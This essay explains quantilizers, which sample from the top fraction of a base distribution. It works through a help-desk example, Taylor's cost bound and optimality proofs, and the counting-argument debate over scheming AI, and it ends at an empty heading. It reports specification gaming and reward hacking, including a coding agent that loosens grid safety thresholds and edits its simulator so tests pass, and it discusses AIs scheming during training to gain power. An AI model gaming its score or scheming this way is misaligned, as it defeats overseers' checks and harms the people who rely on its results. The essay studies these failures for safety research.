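# Judging a quantilizer's safety by counting under its base distribution

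## Quantilizers, proxies and counting arguments

A quantilizer is a decision rule for systems that choose actions by a score. It starts from a stated probability distribution over possible actions, ranks them by score, and draws one at random from the top fraction, say the top tenth. An ordinary optimizer would take the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the rule in 2015 for cases where the score leaves out things people care about.

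The rule's safety depends on what is in that top fraction. If a fifth of it, by probability, is actions that earn their score in the wrong way, the rule will carry out such an action one time in five. Anyone who knows the distribution can do this count. Some well-known arguments about how optimizers go wrong also count possibilities, but nobody has written down the distribution they count under, and critics have attacked them for this.

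### Goal, proxy and bypass

People who want something that is hard to measure usually measure something related instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of test scores as a stand-in for education and step counts for health.

At a company's help desk, for example, customers send in tickets describing their problems. The goal, meaning what the designer wants to happen, is for those problems to be solved. Nobody can check every customer's computer afterwards, so the company counts the tickets that the desk marks as resolved. This count is the proxy, written U, a measurable score that stands in for the goal. The count usually reflects the number of problems solved, since a technician who solves a problem then marks the ticket. But the software also lets a technician mark a ticket as resolved without solving anything. Doing so is a bypass action, which raises the proxy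 in a way that does not serve the goal.

Machine learning researchers usually call such behaviour specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as meeting the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies a classmate's homework is one example. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects some of the better-known cases involving machines. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for velocity grew large legs and fell over.

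An action here is anything the system draws and carries out, whether a single act (closing one ticket), a plan for the day or a whole policy for running the desk. Each action has a cost c ≥ 0, which is the harm it does that the proxy does not record. Marking an unsolved ticket as resolved, for example, may waste a customer's afternoon without lowering the count of resolved tickets. A bypass may have no cost, as when the system closes a ticket about a printer that the customer has already thrown away, while an honest repair may have one, such as taking the mail server down for an hour.

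### Drawing from the top

The base distribution γ is a probability distribution over actions. For the help desk, it could describe how the company's own technicians handle a day's queue of 100 tickets. The figures below are invented. The two bypass plans in the table solve no tickets.

| Plan for the day | Probability under γ | Tickets marked resolved (U) | Serves the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve tickets in order of arrival | 0.600 | 40 | yes |
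| Solve the quick ones first | 0.300 | 55 | yes |
| Find a fault that many tickets share and repair it | 0.080 | 80 | yes |
| Send a stock reply and close the ticket | 0.019 | 95 | no |
| Run a script that closes every ticket on arrival | 0.001 | 100 | no |

A maximizer takes the action with the highest proxy score, so it runs the script every day. A quantilizer starts from the highest score and keeps actions until their total probability under the base distribution γ reaches a chosen fraction q. This fraction measures probability, not the number of actions in the table. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the script (0.001), the stock reply (0.019) and the shared repair (0.080), which add up to exactly 0.1. It then draws from these three in proportion to their weights. Dividing each weight by q gives a 1% chance of the script, 19% of the stock reply and 80% of the shared repair.

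The bypass share is the part of the selected mass that consists of bypass actions. Here it is 0.020 out of 0.100, or 20%.

With q = 0.05 the cut falls in the middle of an action. The two bypass plans use up 0.02 of the mass, and the shared repair supplies only the remaining 0.03, so the quantilizer picks the repair 60% of the time and the bypass share rises to 40%. The general definition has to handle such cases. For q below 1, let M be the lowest score such that the actions scoring above M have a total mass of at most q. The quantilizer then draws action a with probability

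- γ(a)/q, if U(a) is greater than M;
- 0, if U(a) is less than M;
- a share of whatever probability is left over, if U(a) equals M.

Several actions may tie at M. Carey lets the designer order them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the remainder among them in proportion to their base weights. This difference doesn't affect the help-desk example. When the result of an action is uncertain, U is its expected score.

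At q = 1 the quantilizer keeps every action and copies γ, so the help desk runs as its technicians run it, with a bypass share of 2%. As q shrinks towards 0, the quantilizer comes to choose, in Carey's formulation, the best-scoring action in the support of the distribution, which is the set of actions to which γ gives nonzero probability. On the help desk this happens at q = 0.001, where only the script is left.

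A quantilizer can only draw actions in the support of γ. If someone could edit the ticket database so that the counter reads 10,000 on a day with 100 tickets, a maximizer that searches over everything physically possible would choose the edit over the script. No technician has ever made such an edit, and γ gives it probability zero, so a quantilizer cannot draw it at any value of q, however high the edit scores.

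The reason for using a quantilizer is that an intermediate q can solve more problems than either extreme. Copying the technicians solves about 47 problems a day on average. At q = 0.1 the average is 64, because the quantilizer picks the shared repair far more often than the technicians do, which more than makes up for the days it wastes on stock replies. The proxy score keeps rising as q falls further, but the average number of problems solved drops to 48 at q = 0.05 and to zero at q = 0.02, where only bypass plans remain.

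Best-of-N sampling is closely related to quantilization. It draws N actions from a base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so increasing N has roughly the same effect as decreasing q.

### What the rule was meant to prevent

Taylor posted the idea online in September 2015, according to the list of posts on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, and a paper, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", followed that November. The paper proposed an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, the standard model of an idealized agent, which takes whatever action has the highest expected score. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, gives the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash along the way. The score does not include the crash, so the maximizer's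 rule does not penalize it.

The announcement adds more drastic cases. A system told to reduce cancer might find that it can do so by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. A very capable system with almost any task might find that seizing resources helps. If γ describes what people are likely to do, it gives such plans very little probability, and a quantilizer will seldom draw them even when they score highest. The ranking also pushes the system towards better results than people usually get. MIRI calls this a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

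Taylor was also trying to repair an older idea, satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough. The familiar complaint about satisficers is that building a maximizer and handing it the job may well be good enough. This need not be an effective way to quantilize, because handing over the job is itself an action, and the quantilizer will rarely take it if the base distribution γ gives it little probability. Taylor supported this intuition with a bound on the quantilizer's expected cost, which for q = 0.1 is at most ten times the expected cost of sampling from γ directly.

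*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates why this might work. A random pick from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple is very likely fine, and nobody has to vouch for any particular apple. Selecting as hard as possible by an imperfect criterion may yield only bad apples. The essay also raises the question of where a trusted heap comes from. This is the proposal's main weakness, and human behaviour is not automatically a trustworthy source. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can already have large errors close to the base distribution, and that a system's exposure depends on whether its method can produce and favour the bad behaviour. If the technicians close unsolved tickets every Friday afternoon, a distribution that copies them will contain many such closures, and ranking by resolved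 tickets will bring them to the top.

Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (January 2016) gives a second account of the rule and ties it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In its example, the output of ordinary paperclip factories correlates with their usefulness to their owners, but a factory with extremely high output is probably bad for its owner. More generally, a proxy may be accurate on average over γ but very wrong where γ has little mass. If one assumes the worst about where the errors lie, a quantilizer is the cautious way to use such a proxy.

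LessWrong's page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design one could build. That is not much of a drawback here, because the rule is interesting for how explicit its odds are.

### The counting argument

A counting argument infers that the actual outcome probably has a property because most possible outcomes have it. In the basic form given in the essay *counting arguments in ai safety*, we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The argument applies to proxies as follows.

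1. Of all the ways to score very highly on a proxy, most bypass the goal.
2. A strong optimizer will find some way to score very highly.
3. So a strong optimizer will probably bypass the goal.

The first step looks plausible in the help desk example. Resolving 100 tickets honestly means solving 100 problems, and there are few ways to do that in a day, but there are many ways to get 100 tickets marked as resolved without doing so. A script can close tickets on arrival or merge them all into an old ticket that has already been solved. A change to the contact form can keep people from submitting hard tickets.

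Much of the argument's force comes from the idea that a stronger search finds more places where a proxy overstates the true value. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, holds that a powerful optimizer of a proxy U will in effect seek out these places, and that a wider search finds smaller loopholes. In one of its examples, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates off by about $2, and five are worth minus $20 each, with estimates off by about $100. Choosing the action with the highest estimate gives a bad action about nine times in ten. This happens because the estimates for the bad actions have a much wider spread of errors, not because bad actions are in the majority. Selection for overestimated actions and a large share of bad actions are therefore separate reasons for worry, though writers on the subject often conflate them.

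Not every proxy fails when a system optimizes for it. Arbital concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for failure, and notes that picking the highest proxy value is still the best policy in the simple case where proxy and target are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a correlation between proxy and target in some reference distribution does not show that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target, but that it does not follow that every proxy becomes harmful.

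The most recent related formal result is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). In the paper's example, a coding agent runs the software of an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could patch the score against this failure, but according to the paper they cannot list all such failures in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable maximizer of a fixed score over outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the score carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how good and bad outcomes are distributed. One of its conditions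 is that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, which the paper names as a limitation.

Some arguments against proxies don't involve counting. Neth examines a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about a world with limited resources, in which the proxy tracks only some of the features that matter. Maximizing the proxy then drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could be used to raise the score instead. For example, technicians scored on closed tickets could use the time they spend solving problems to close more tickets. Neth adds that this makes things worse than before only if the neglected features matter enough, for instance if one of them is currently above its minimum and no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it.

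The counting argument has a different weakness. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a related counting argument about the goals that AI systems acquire in training. They object that moving from "most" to "probably" relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities we have no reason to rank should get equal probability. They argue that nobody has justified those equal probabilities, and that the process that picks the outcome may heavily favour a rare kind.

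In the help desk example, the weights make a large difference. Two of the three plans in the top tenth are bypass plans, so someone who treated the three as equally likely would put the chance of a bypass at two in three. The quantilizer draws by γ, which makes the chance one in five. *Counting arguments in ai safety* observes that "random" means nothing until we know the structure of the sampling process, and for most of the systems that people argue about, that structure is in dispute. A quantilizer, by contrast, does draw at random, from weights that its designer has stated.

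## How to compute a quantilizer's risk from its base distribution

Once a designer has stated the weights, a single division gives the chance of a bypass. Let T be the top fraction q, the part of the base distribution that the quantilizer keeps, and let B be the set of all bypass actions. T has mass q by construction, and the quantilizer draws each action in T with probability γ(a)/q. Adding up these probabilities over the bypass actions in T gives

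chance of a bypass = γ(B ∩ T) / q,

where B ∩ T stands for the bypass actions that make the cut. This is the bypass share. The bypass actions that make the cut cannot have more mass than all bypass actions together, so the chance is never more than γ(B)/q.

When the cut splits an action's probability mass, as with the shared repair at q = 0.05, T contains only enough of that mass to bring T's total to q.

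The upper limit γ(B)/q is much easier to find than the exact share. The company only needs to know how often its technicians bypass the goal, which it could learn by auditing ordinary days. The exact share also depends on how the plans rank, because that determines how much of the bypass mass is in T. If all of it is, the exact share equals the limit. Once q is as small as γ(B), the limit reaches 100% and is useless.

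### Where the bypass plans rank

Suppose the company disables the stock reply and retrains its technicians, who now choose a bypass plan on only one day in a thousand, so γ(B) = 0.001. Suppose also that every bypass plan scores in the top 1%, and that the other 0.009 of probability in the top 1% belongs to plans that solve tickets. The bypass share then depends on q and on how the plans rank within the top 1%.

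| Fraction q | Bypass plans score highest | Bypass plans spread evenly through the top 1% | Bypass plans rank below the solving plans in the top 1% | Limit γ(B)/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.005 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The order makes no difference when q is 0.01 or more, because T then contains all the bypass plans. Below 0.01, the order matters. At q = 0.001, the same technicians with the same rate of bypasses can give a quantilizer that always bypasses the goal or one that never does, depending on the order. In general, lowering q raises the share of bypasses in T if the actions it drops contain a smaller proportion of bypasses than the actions it keeps.

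For the help desk, the realistic column is the one where bypass plans score highest, but other proxies behave differently. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a form of best-of-N sampling that considers only outputs that pass a proxy test of safety. Some unsafe outputs also pass, and the system chooses them more often as N grows if the learned reward is especially prone to overrate them by a wide margin. In a control simulation where large overestimates were no more common for unsafe outputs than for safe ones, the rate of unsafe choices fell to zero by N = 32.

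*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains a count of the same form. Its agent moves among n states with rewards between 0 and 1, and in up to k corrupt states the observed reward may be wrong. The agent visits every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Those states therefore have equal weight, so if there are s of them, the chance of ending up in a corrupt one is at most k/s.

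The paper also assumes that high observed rewards are common enough for at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states to pass the threshold δ. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least 3.2% of states then pass, and the agent ends up in a corrupt one at most 3.2% of the time. It loses at most about 0.06 in average reward compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, even if an adversary chose which states to corrupt. Agents that seek the highest observed reward can lose nearly all the true reward under the same conditions.

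The risk depends on whether the agent samples states or policies. If it sampled from high-scoring policies, many of them might collect their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes. The bypass share could then be close to 100% even if the environment had only one corrupt state. The formula for the share still holds, but the distribution over policies gives that state far more weight.

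A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a short online introduction, raises the related worry that a very capable system could generate thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. The commenter's children do something similar when they earn points for trying new foods and argue that a trivially modified old food should count as new. With a fixed γ, the variations would not make the action more likely, since a thousand variants of the help desk's script have to share whatever mass the script had. They would make it more likely if the system drew up its own list of candidates and gave each entry equal weight, because the system would then be choosing its own base distribution.

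### From share to expected cost

The bypass share counts all bypasses equally, though some may do far more harm than others. Take the retrained help desk at q = 0.01, where the share is 10%. If every bypass has a cost of 1, say an hour of a customer's time, the expected cost of bypasses is 0.1 a day. Suppose that one of the bypass plans clears the queue by wiping the company's records, at a cost of 1,000,000, and that γ gives it a probability of one in a million. The share is still 10%, but the quantilizer picks this plan with a probability of one in 10,000, which raises the expected cost to about 100 a day, a thousand times what it was.

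The share also leaves out the costs of plans that serve the goal, but the company wants to limit the expected cost over everything the quantilizer might do.

Taylor's bound does this. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. The proof starts from a cap that Carey calls the quantilizer property:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

For actions that score above the threshold M the two sides are equal, and for actions below it Q(a) is zero. An action at the threshold contributes at most its whole mass to T, so its probability cannot exceed γ(a)/q either. Now multiply both sides by the cost c(a) and add up over all actions:

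Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing from γ directly. At q = 0.01, the factor 1/q is 100. The multiplication step is valid only because costs are never negative. Setting c = 1 for bypass actions and 0 for all others recovers the limit γ(B)/q on the share of bypass actions.

With the record-wiping plan included, the technicians' own expected cost is about 1 a day, nearly all of it from that plan, which they carry out once in a million days. The bound at q = 0.01 is therefore about 100 a day, and the quantilizer reaches it because every costly plan is in the top 1%.

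The proof doesn't depend on the proxy, so the bound would hold even if the company ranked plans by tickets lost or a saboteur chose the ranking. But the bound is only relative to γ, and a hundred times the harm that technicians do may be more than a company can tolerate. The bound also covers only a single draw, and the factor can compound when a system quantilizes many choices separately.

### Why no other rule does better

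Suppose the designer knows only that the cost is never negative, and wants a rule whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ for every such cost function. Taylor also proved that, among all the rules that meet this requirement, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score.

Every permitted rule must keep the probability of each action a at or below the cap γ(a)/q. To prove this, let p(a) be the probability that a rule gives action a, and suppose that p(a) exceeds the cap for one action. Define a cost function that is 1/γ(a) for that action and zero for every other. The expected cost is then exactly 1 under γ and p(a)/γ(a) under the rule, which is more than the 1/q permitted. If γ(a) is zero, any positive cost on that action breaks the limit, because the expected cost under γ is zero.

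The remaining step is to divide a total probability of 1 among the actions, without exceeding any action's cap, so that the average score is as high as possible. The solution is the quantilizer, which fills the highest-scoring action to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the probability runs out. For the original five plans at q = 0.1, the caps on the script, the stock reply and the shared repair add up to 100%, so nothing is left for the other plans.

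Finance has a version of the same result. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) shows that it equals the highest expected loss an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if no probability may grow by more than a fixed factor, which is 20 for the worst 5%. A quantilizer plays the adversary's role with the proxy score in place of the loss. It multiplies no probability by more than 1/q and obtains the average score of the top fraction q.

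The theorem also explains why the rule draws at random instead of always taking, say, the action at the 95th percentile, which readers of *explained simply quantilizers* ask about. A rule that always takes the same action a gives it probability 1, which is 1/γ(a) times its probability under γ. With a million equally likely actions, that factor is a million, and all the hidden cost might come from that one action. Carey points out that such a rule has no limit on its losses when there is a continuum of actions, each with probability zero.

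Another reader suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles to avoid the very top. This respects the same caps as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, so it has the same worst-case guarantee on cost, but its proxy score is lower. Whether avoiding the top is worth the lower score depends on where the harmful plans rank, which the theorem assumes the designer doesn't know. In the company's case, cutting off the top 0.1% removes every bypass plan if those plans score highest, but removes only good plans if the bypass plans rank below the solving plans.

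One commenter there considers the optimality theorem the important part of the proposal. Keeping a system close to a trusted policy is now routine, since the usual methods for training language models on human preferences penalize moving away from the starting model. Taylor added a proof of which way of staying close is best when the designer can name a safe policy but knows almost nothing about the cost. The commenter notes that best-of-N sampling and training with such a penalty are optimal under other criteria, so the theorem gives a reason to quantilize only to designers who care about the worst-case cost.

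### The proxy as an estimate

Taylor's second account of the rule, which treats the proxy as an estimate of true value, leads to the same result. Let f(a) be the true value of an action, and suppose the designer knows that U is off by at most k on average under γ. An adversary picks f within this limit and tries to make the designer's choice turn out badly. The adversary gains nothing by making an action better than its score, so all the error goes into overestimates, and U − f plays the part of the cost c. Its average under γ is at most k. By Taylor's bound, a quantilizer then has an expected true value of at least

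(its average proxy score) − k/q.

Against this adversary, the designer's best choice is always a quantilizer for some q, or doing nothing if even the best guarantee is negative. If a rule raises action probabilities by at most a factor of 1/q, the adversary can put all the error on an action that reaches this maximum and make the rule lose k/q. Among rules with the same maximum, the quantilizer has the highest score.

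In the original help desk example, the two bypass plans make the count of resolved tickets exceed the number of problems solved by an average of 1.905 a day. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's average score is 83.05. Subtracting 1.905/0.1 gives a guaranteed average of at least 64 problems solved a day. The true average is also 64, because all the overcounting happens in the top tenth. If some technicians also closed unsolved tickets on slow days outside the top tenth, the guarantee would be lower than the true result.

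Researchers have since derived versions with other assumptions about the error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that generate several responses and select one with an imperfect reward model. It assumes a limit on the average squared error under the base model, instead of on the average error. If ε is the square root of that average squared error, a quantilizer's expected error is at most ε/√q, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. At q = 0.01, the factor 1/√q is 10, compared with the factor of 1/q = 100 in the bound based on average error.

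Despite the apparent large improvement, this limit can be much looser than Taylor's because squaring gives enormous weight to rare, large errors. With the record-wiping plan, ε is about 1,000, so the limit at q = 0.01 is about 10,000, while Taylor's bound is about 100. Squared error is the better starting point only when no single action can produce an error as large as that plan's.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on every selection method. They compare a method with a target policy and measure how thinly the base model covers that policy by a coefficient C, the average ratio of the target's probability to the base model's over responses that the target would give. If the target is a q-quantilizer, C is 1/q. For any method, and for any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, some true reward and some reward model within the error limit leave the method at least ¼·ε√C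 short of a target with that C. More computing power doesn't help, because the method lacks information about the true reward.

The most recent version comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume only that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy, which takes the place of γ, and they look for the policy that does best under the worst such reward. This produces a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared distance of the ratios p(a)/γ(a) from 1, instead of a hard cap on each ratio. The penalty matters more as r falls. For a quantilizer this divergence is 1/q − 1, so it grows as q shrinks. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward outside the reference policy's support, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad. Their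 guarantee therefore covers only policies that stay within that support, as a quantilizer automatically does.

### When the proxy also misses benefits

All of this assumes that costs are never negative, which means the proxy may leave out harms but not benefits. Carey drops this assumption and models the true value of an action as its proxy score plus an unrecorded value, which can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the unrecorded value averages at least −k under γ. The results depend on whether the unrecorded value of a single action has an upper limit, a lower limit or neither.

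Suppose it has a ceiling m, so that no action does more than m of unrecorded good, while the harm can be as large as you like. The distance from the ceiling is then a cost in Taylor's sense. It is never negative, and under γ it averages at most k + m. Applying the bound to it shows that the quantilizer's true value is at least

(its average proxy score) − k/q − m(1 − q)/q.

With m = 0 this is Taylor's guarantee, but it gets worse quickly as m grows. Suppose that on nine days out of ten the technicians' plans do 5 units of good that the ticket count misses, such as calming an angry customer, and on the tenth day they do 45 units of unrecorded harm. These cancel out, so k is zero and an audit of averages finds nothing wrong. If the harmful plans also have the highest scores, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 carries one out every day and loses 45 units each time, the maximum the formula allows. Carey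 proves that no other rule has a better guarantee in this setting, so a quantilizer is still the best choice, though a poor one. Only one of the three tasks in Carey's experiments, a pinball video game, has such a ceiling.

Now suppose there is a floor instead. No action does more than m of unrecorded harm, and the unrecorded good has no limit. Quantilizers lose their advantage here. A maximizer is sure of its top score minus m, copying γ is sure of γ's average score minus k, and no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. (Carey's wording of the theorem limits every strategy to the worse of the two, which can't be right, since a maximizer or a copier can attain the better one. The proof supports the version given here.)

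On the original help desk, copying the technicians scores 49 on average, quantilizing at q = 0.1 scores 83, and maximizing scores 100. With k = 5, if no plan can hide more than 30 units of harm, the maximizer is guaranteed at least 70, the quantilizer 53 and the copier 44. If plans can hide up to 100 units, the copier is still guaranteed 44, but the maximizer's guarantee falls to 0 and the quantilizer could score as low as −17. The quantilizer doesn't have the best guarantee in either case.

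With neither a ceiling nor a floor, copying γ exactly is the only strategy with any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some actions more often than γ does and others less often. An adversary can put a large unrecorded harm on one of the first kind and an unrecorded benefit on one of the second, sized so that the two cancel under γ. Suppose that solving tickets in order of arrival, which the technicians do 60% of the time, has an unrecorded benefit of 2 because it keeps patient customers loyal, and that the shared repair, with a mass of 0.08, has an unrecorded harm of 15. Each contributes 1.2 to the technicians' average, with opposite signs. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 never works in order of arrival and picks the repair 80% of the time, so it loses 12 a day. If both the benefit and the harm were a thousand times larger, the technicians would still break even, but the quantilizer would lose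 12,000 a day.

Taylor had already worried about a case of this kind. In the original account, Taylor suggests measuring an action's cost by how much worse it is expected to be than doing nothing, and setting the cost to zero if the action is better. Costs are then never negative, so the bound on expected cost always holds, but it may be far too loose to be useful. Many ordinary actions may turn out very good or very bad in the long run because of butterfly effects, in which small causes lead to large and distant consequences. People can't tell which, so for them the good and bad prospects of any one action average out. A superintelligent system might be able to tell, and the expected values it works with could then be extreme even for ordinary actions.

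Suppose half of γ's mass is on plans that such a system expects to end up 1,000 units better than doing nothing, and half is on plans it expects to end up 1,000 units worse. The technicians break even on average, but their expected cost, which ignores the good half, is 500. At q = 0.01 the bound allows an expected cost of 50,000, which is 50 times the cost of the worst plan. A quantilizer might keep most of the cost under γ but lose the benefits that offset it. MIRI lists this among the proposal's known weaknesses.

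It is less clear that the loss would occur. If the distant effects of a plan are unrelated to its proxy score, the top 1% contains good and bad plans in the same proportions as γ does, and their effects still cancel out on average. The quantilizer does worse than the technicians only if high-scoring plans tend to have worse distant effects than the rest. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

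## How to tell whether the indifference objection applies to a count

Belrose and Pope object that counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference. Their objection might seem to apply to the bypass share, because it is a count of possibilities.

The principle of indifference is more plausible than its reputation suggests. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, defends it by treating a probability as a measure of how much reason someone has to believe something. On this view, a person with no reason to prefer A to B has equal reason to believe each. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, goes further and calls the principle a necessary truth. If you know only that a pack of cards is shuffled, it makes no sense to think the king of hearts more likely than the ace of spades. The principle becomes problematic when there are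 several ways to list the possibilities.

### Three answers about one chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1888. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if its other end lands on the arc opposite. If all positions for that end are equally likely, the answer is 1/3.
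- Fix the chord's direction instead. The chord crosses the radius perpendicular to it, and is longer than a side if it crosses the inner half. If all crossing points are equally likely, the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies within a smaller circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area. If all midpoints are equally likely, the answer is 1/4.

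In *Problems for Probability*, Norton quotes Bertrand's conclusion that none of the three answers is wrong, none is correct, and the question is badly posed.

Philosophers have tried to rescue the principle of indifference either by splitting the question into several questions with one answer each or by showing that it has a single right answer. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that the first approach fails and that there is no reason to expect the second to succeed. Shackel rules out 1/4, because one point, the centre, has to stand for every diameter, but that leaves both 1/3 and 1/2. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, argue that it doesn't help to replace indifference with the maximum entropy principle, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. Shackel's later book, also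 called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, proposes limiting the cases to which the principle of indifference applies.

The same problem arises with finitely many possibilities, not just with infinitely many chords. Norton imagines two coins on display and asks how likely it is that both show heads. There could be zero, one or two heads, and counting these equally suggests 1/3. Anyone who has studied coin tossing will want to count "one head" twice, since either coin could be the one showing it, and will answer 1/4. That is correct if someone tossed both coins fairly. But a collector who wants visitors to see both sides of a rare coin will always lay out one head and one tail, so the probability of two heads is zero. We can't tell from any list of the possibilities whether the coins were tossed or arranged by a collector.

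### The case against counting arguments

Belrose and Pope criticize a passage in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later. The argument is that many different long-term goals could lead a system to scheme in this way, while a system that scores well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There would therefore be "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well, and we should expect training to produce a schemer.

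Their main reply is a parallel argument with a false conclusion. It concerns a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the 992 examples right can give any answers to the other problems, so nearly all such functions are useless outside the training set. If all such functions were equally likely, the chance of getting more than half of the other problems right would be roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million. Yet networks trained on this task generalize to new problems.

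Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the useless functions. The researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data, and got some that were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance elsewhere. These networks were often close neighbours of the good ones that ordinary training finds. So the bad networks exist in great numbers, but ordinary training avoids them.

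They aren't persuaded by the fact that indifference works for dice either, since people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so without some account of why training wouldn't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope answer that this applies indifference to an ill-defined set of "ways", and that by the same reasoning we should have expected networks to overfit, meaning that they fit their training examples but fail on new ones.

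In an online reply, Carlsmith asks us to guess where Bob had dinner, knowing only that his city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. It seems reasonable to give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. Suppose we then learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about the afternoon, but we learn little from this about where he had dinner. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had checked for it. Carlsmith also grants that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh the count.

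It seems right that a possibility can deserve attention before anyone knows the process behind it, and Bertrand's chord paradox doesn't refute this. But a designer who has to choose q needs a number, and "hefty" doesn't provide one.

Other commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay object that the parallel argument counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and simple functions correspond to more parameter settings than complicated ones, so counting settings can favour networks that generalize. One reader asks what the counting contributes if some possibilities are far more probable than others. Another answers that you multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities. One calculates a bypass share the same way.

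### Indifference at the right level

Huemer tries to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Sue has driven 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But Sue's average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and a trip of under an hour and a half means an average speed above 66.7. If all speeds are equally likely, the probability is 2/3.

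Huemer's rule is to apply indifference at the level that explains the others. Over a fixed distance, speed causes duration, so the answer is 2/3. In another example, someone draws a marble from a bag that holds only red, blue or green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Applying indifference to the lamp's states gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while applying it to the marble's colors gives 1/3. Huemer chooses 1/3 because the marble determines the state of the lamp.

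The restriction doesn't settle every case. Huemer admits that sometimes neither description is more basic than the other, and that sometimes we don't know which level is the most basic. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, can't see how the restriction would apply to a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance of a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if we are indifferent about lengths and 1/4 if we are indifferent about the areas of the faces.

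Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they think it would save the counting argument for scheming only if an AI system's goals explain its behaviour. In their view, talk of goals is a way to summarize patterns of behaviour, so goals are the wrong level at which to apply indifference.

For a quantilizer, the most basic level is the draw from γ, because everything the system does afterwards follows from it. We don't need indifference at that level, since the designer has already stated the chances. The relevant rule is the Principal Principle, by which we should match our degree of belief to a known chance. Some philosophers have argued that anyone who accepts this rule must also accept some indifference. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) finds a false premise in their argument and shows that one can coherently accept the first principle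 without the second. A reader who fully agrees with Belrose and Pope can therefore still put the help desk's chance of a bypass at 20%.

### The re-description test

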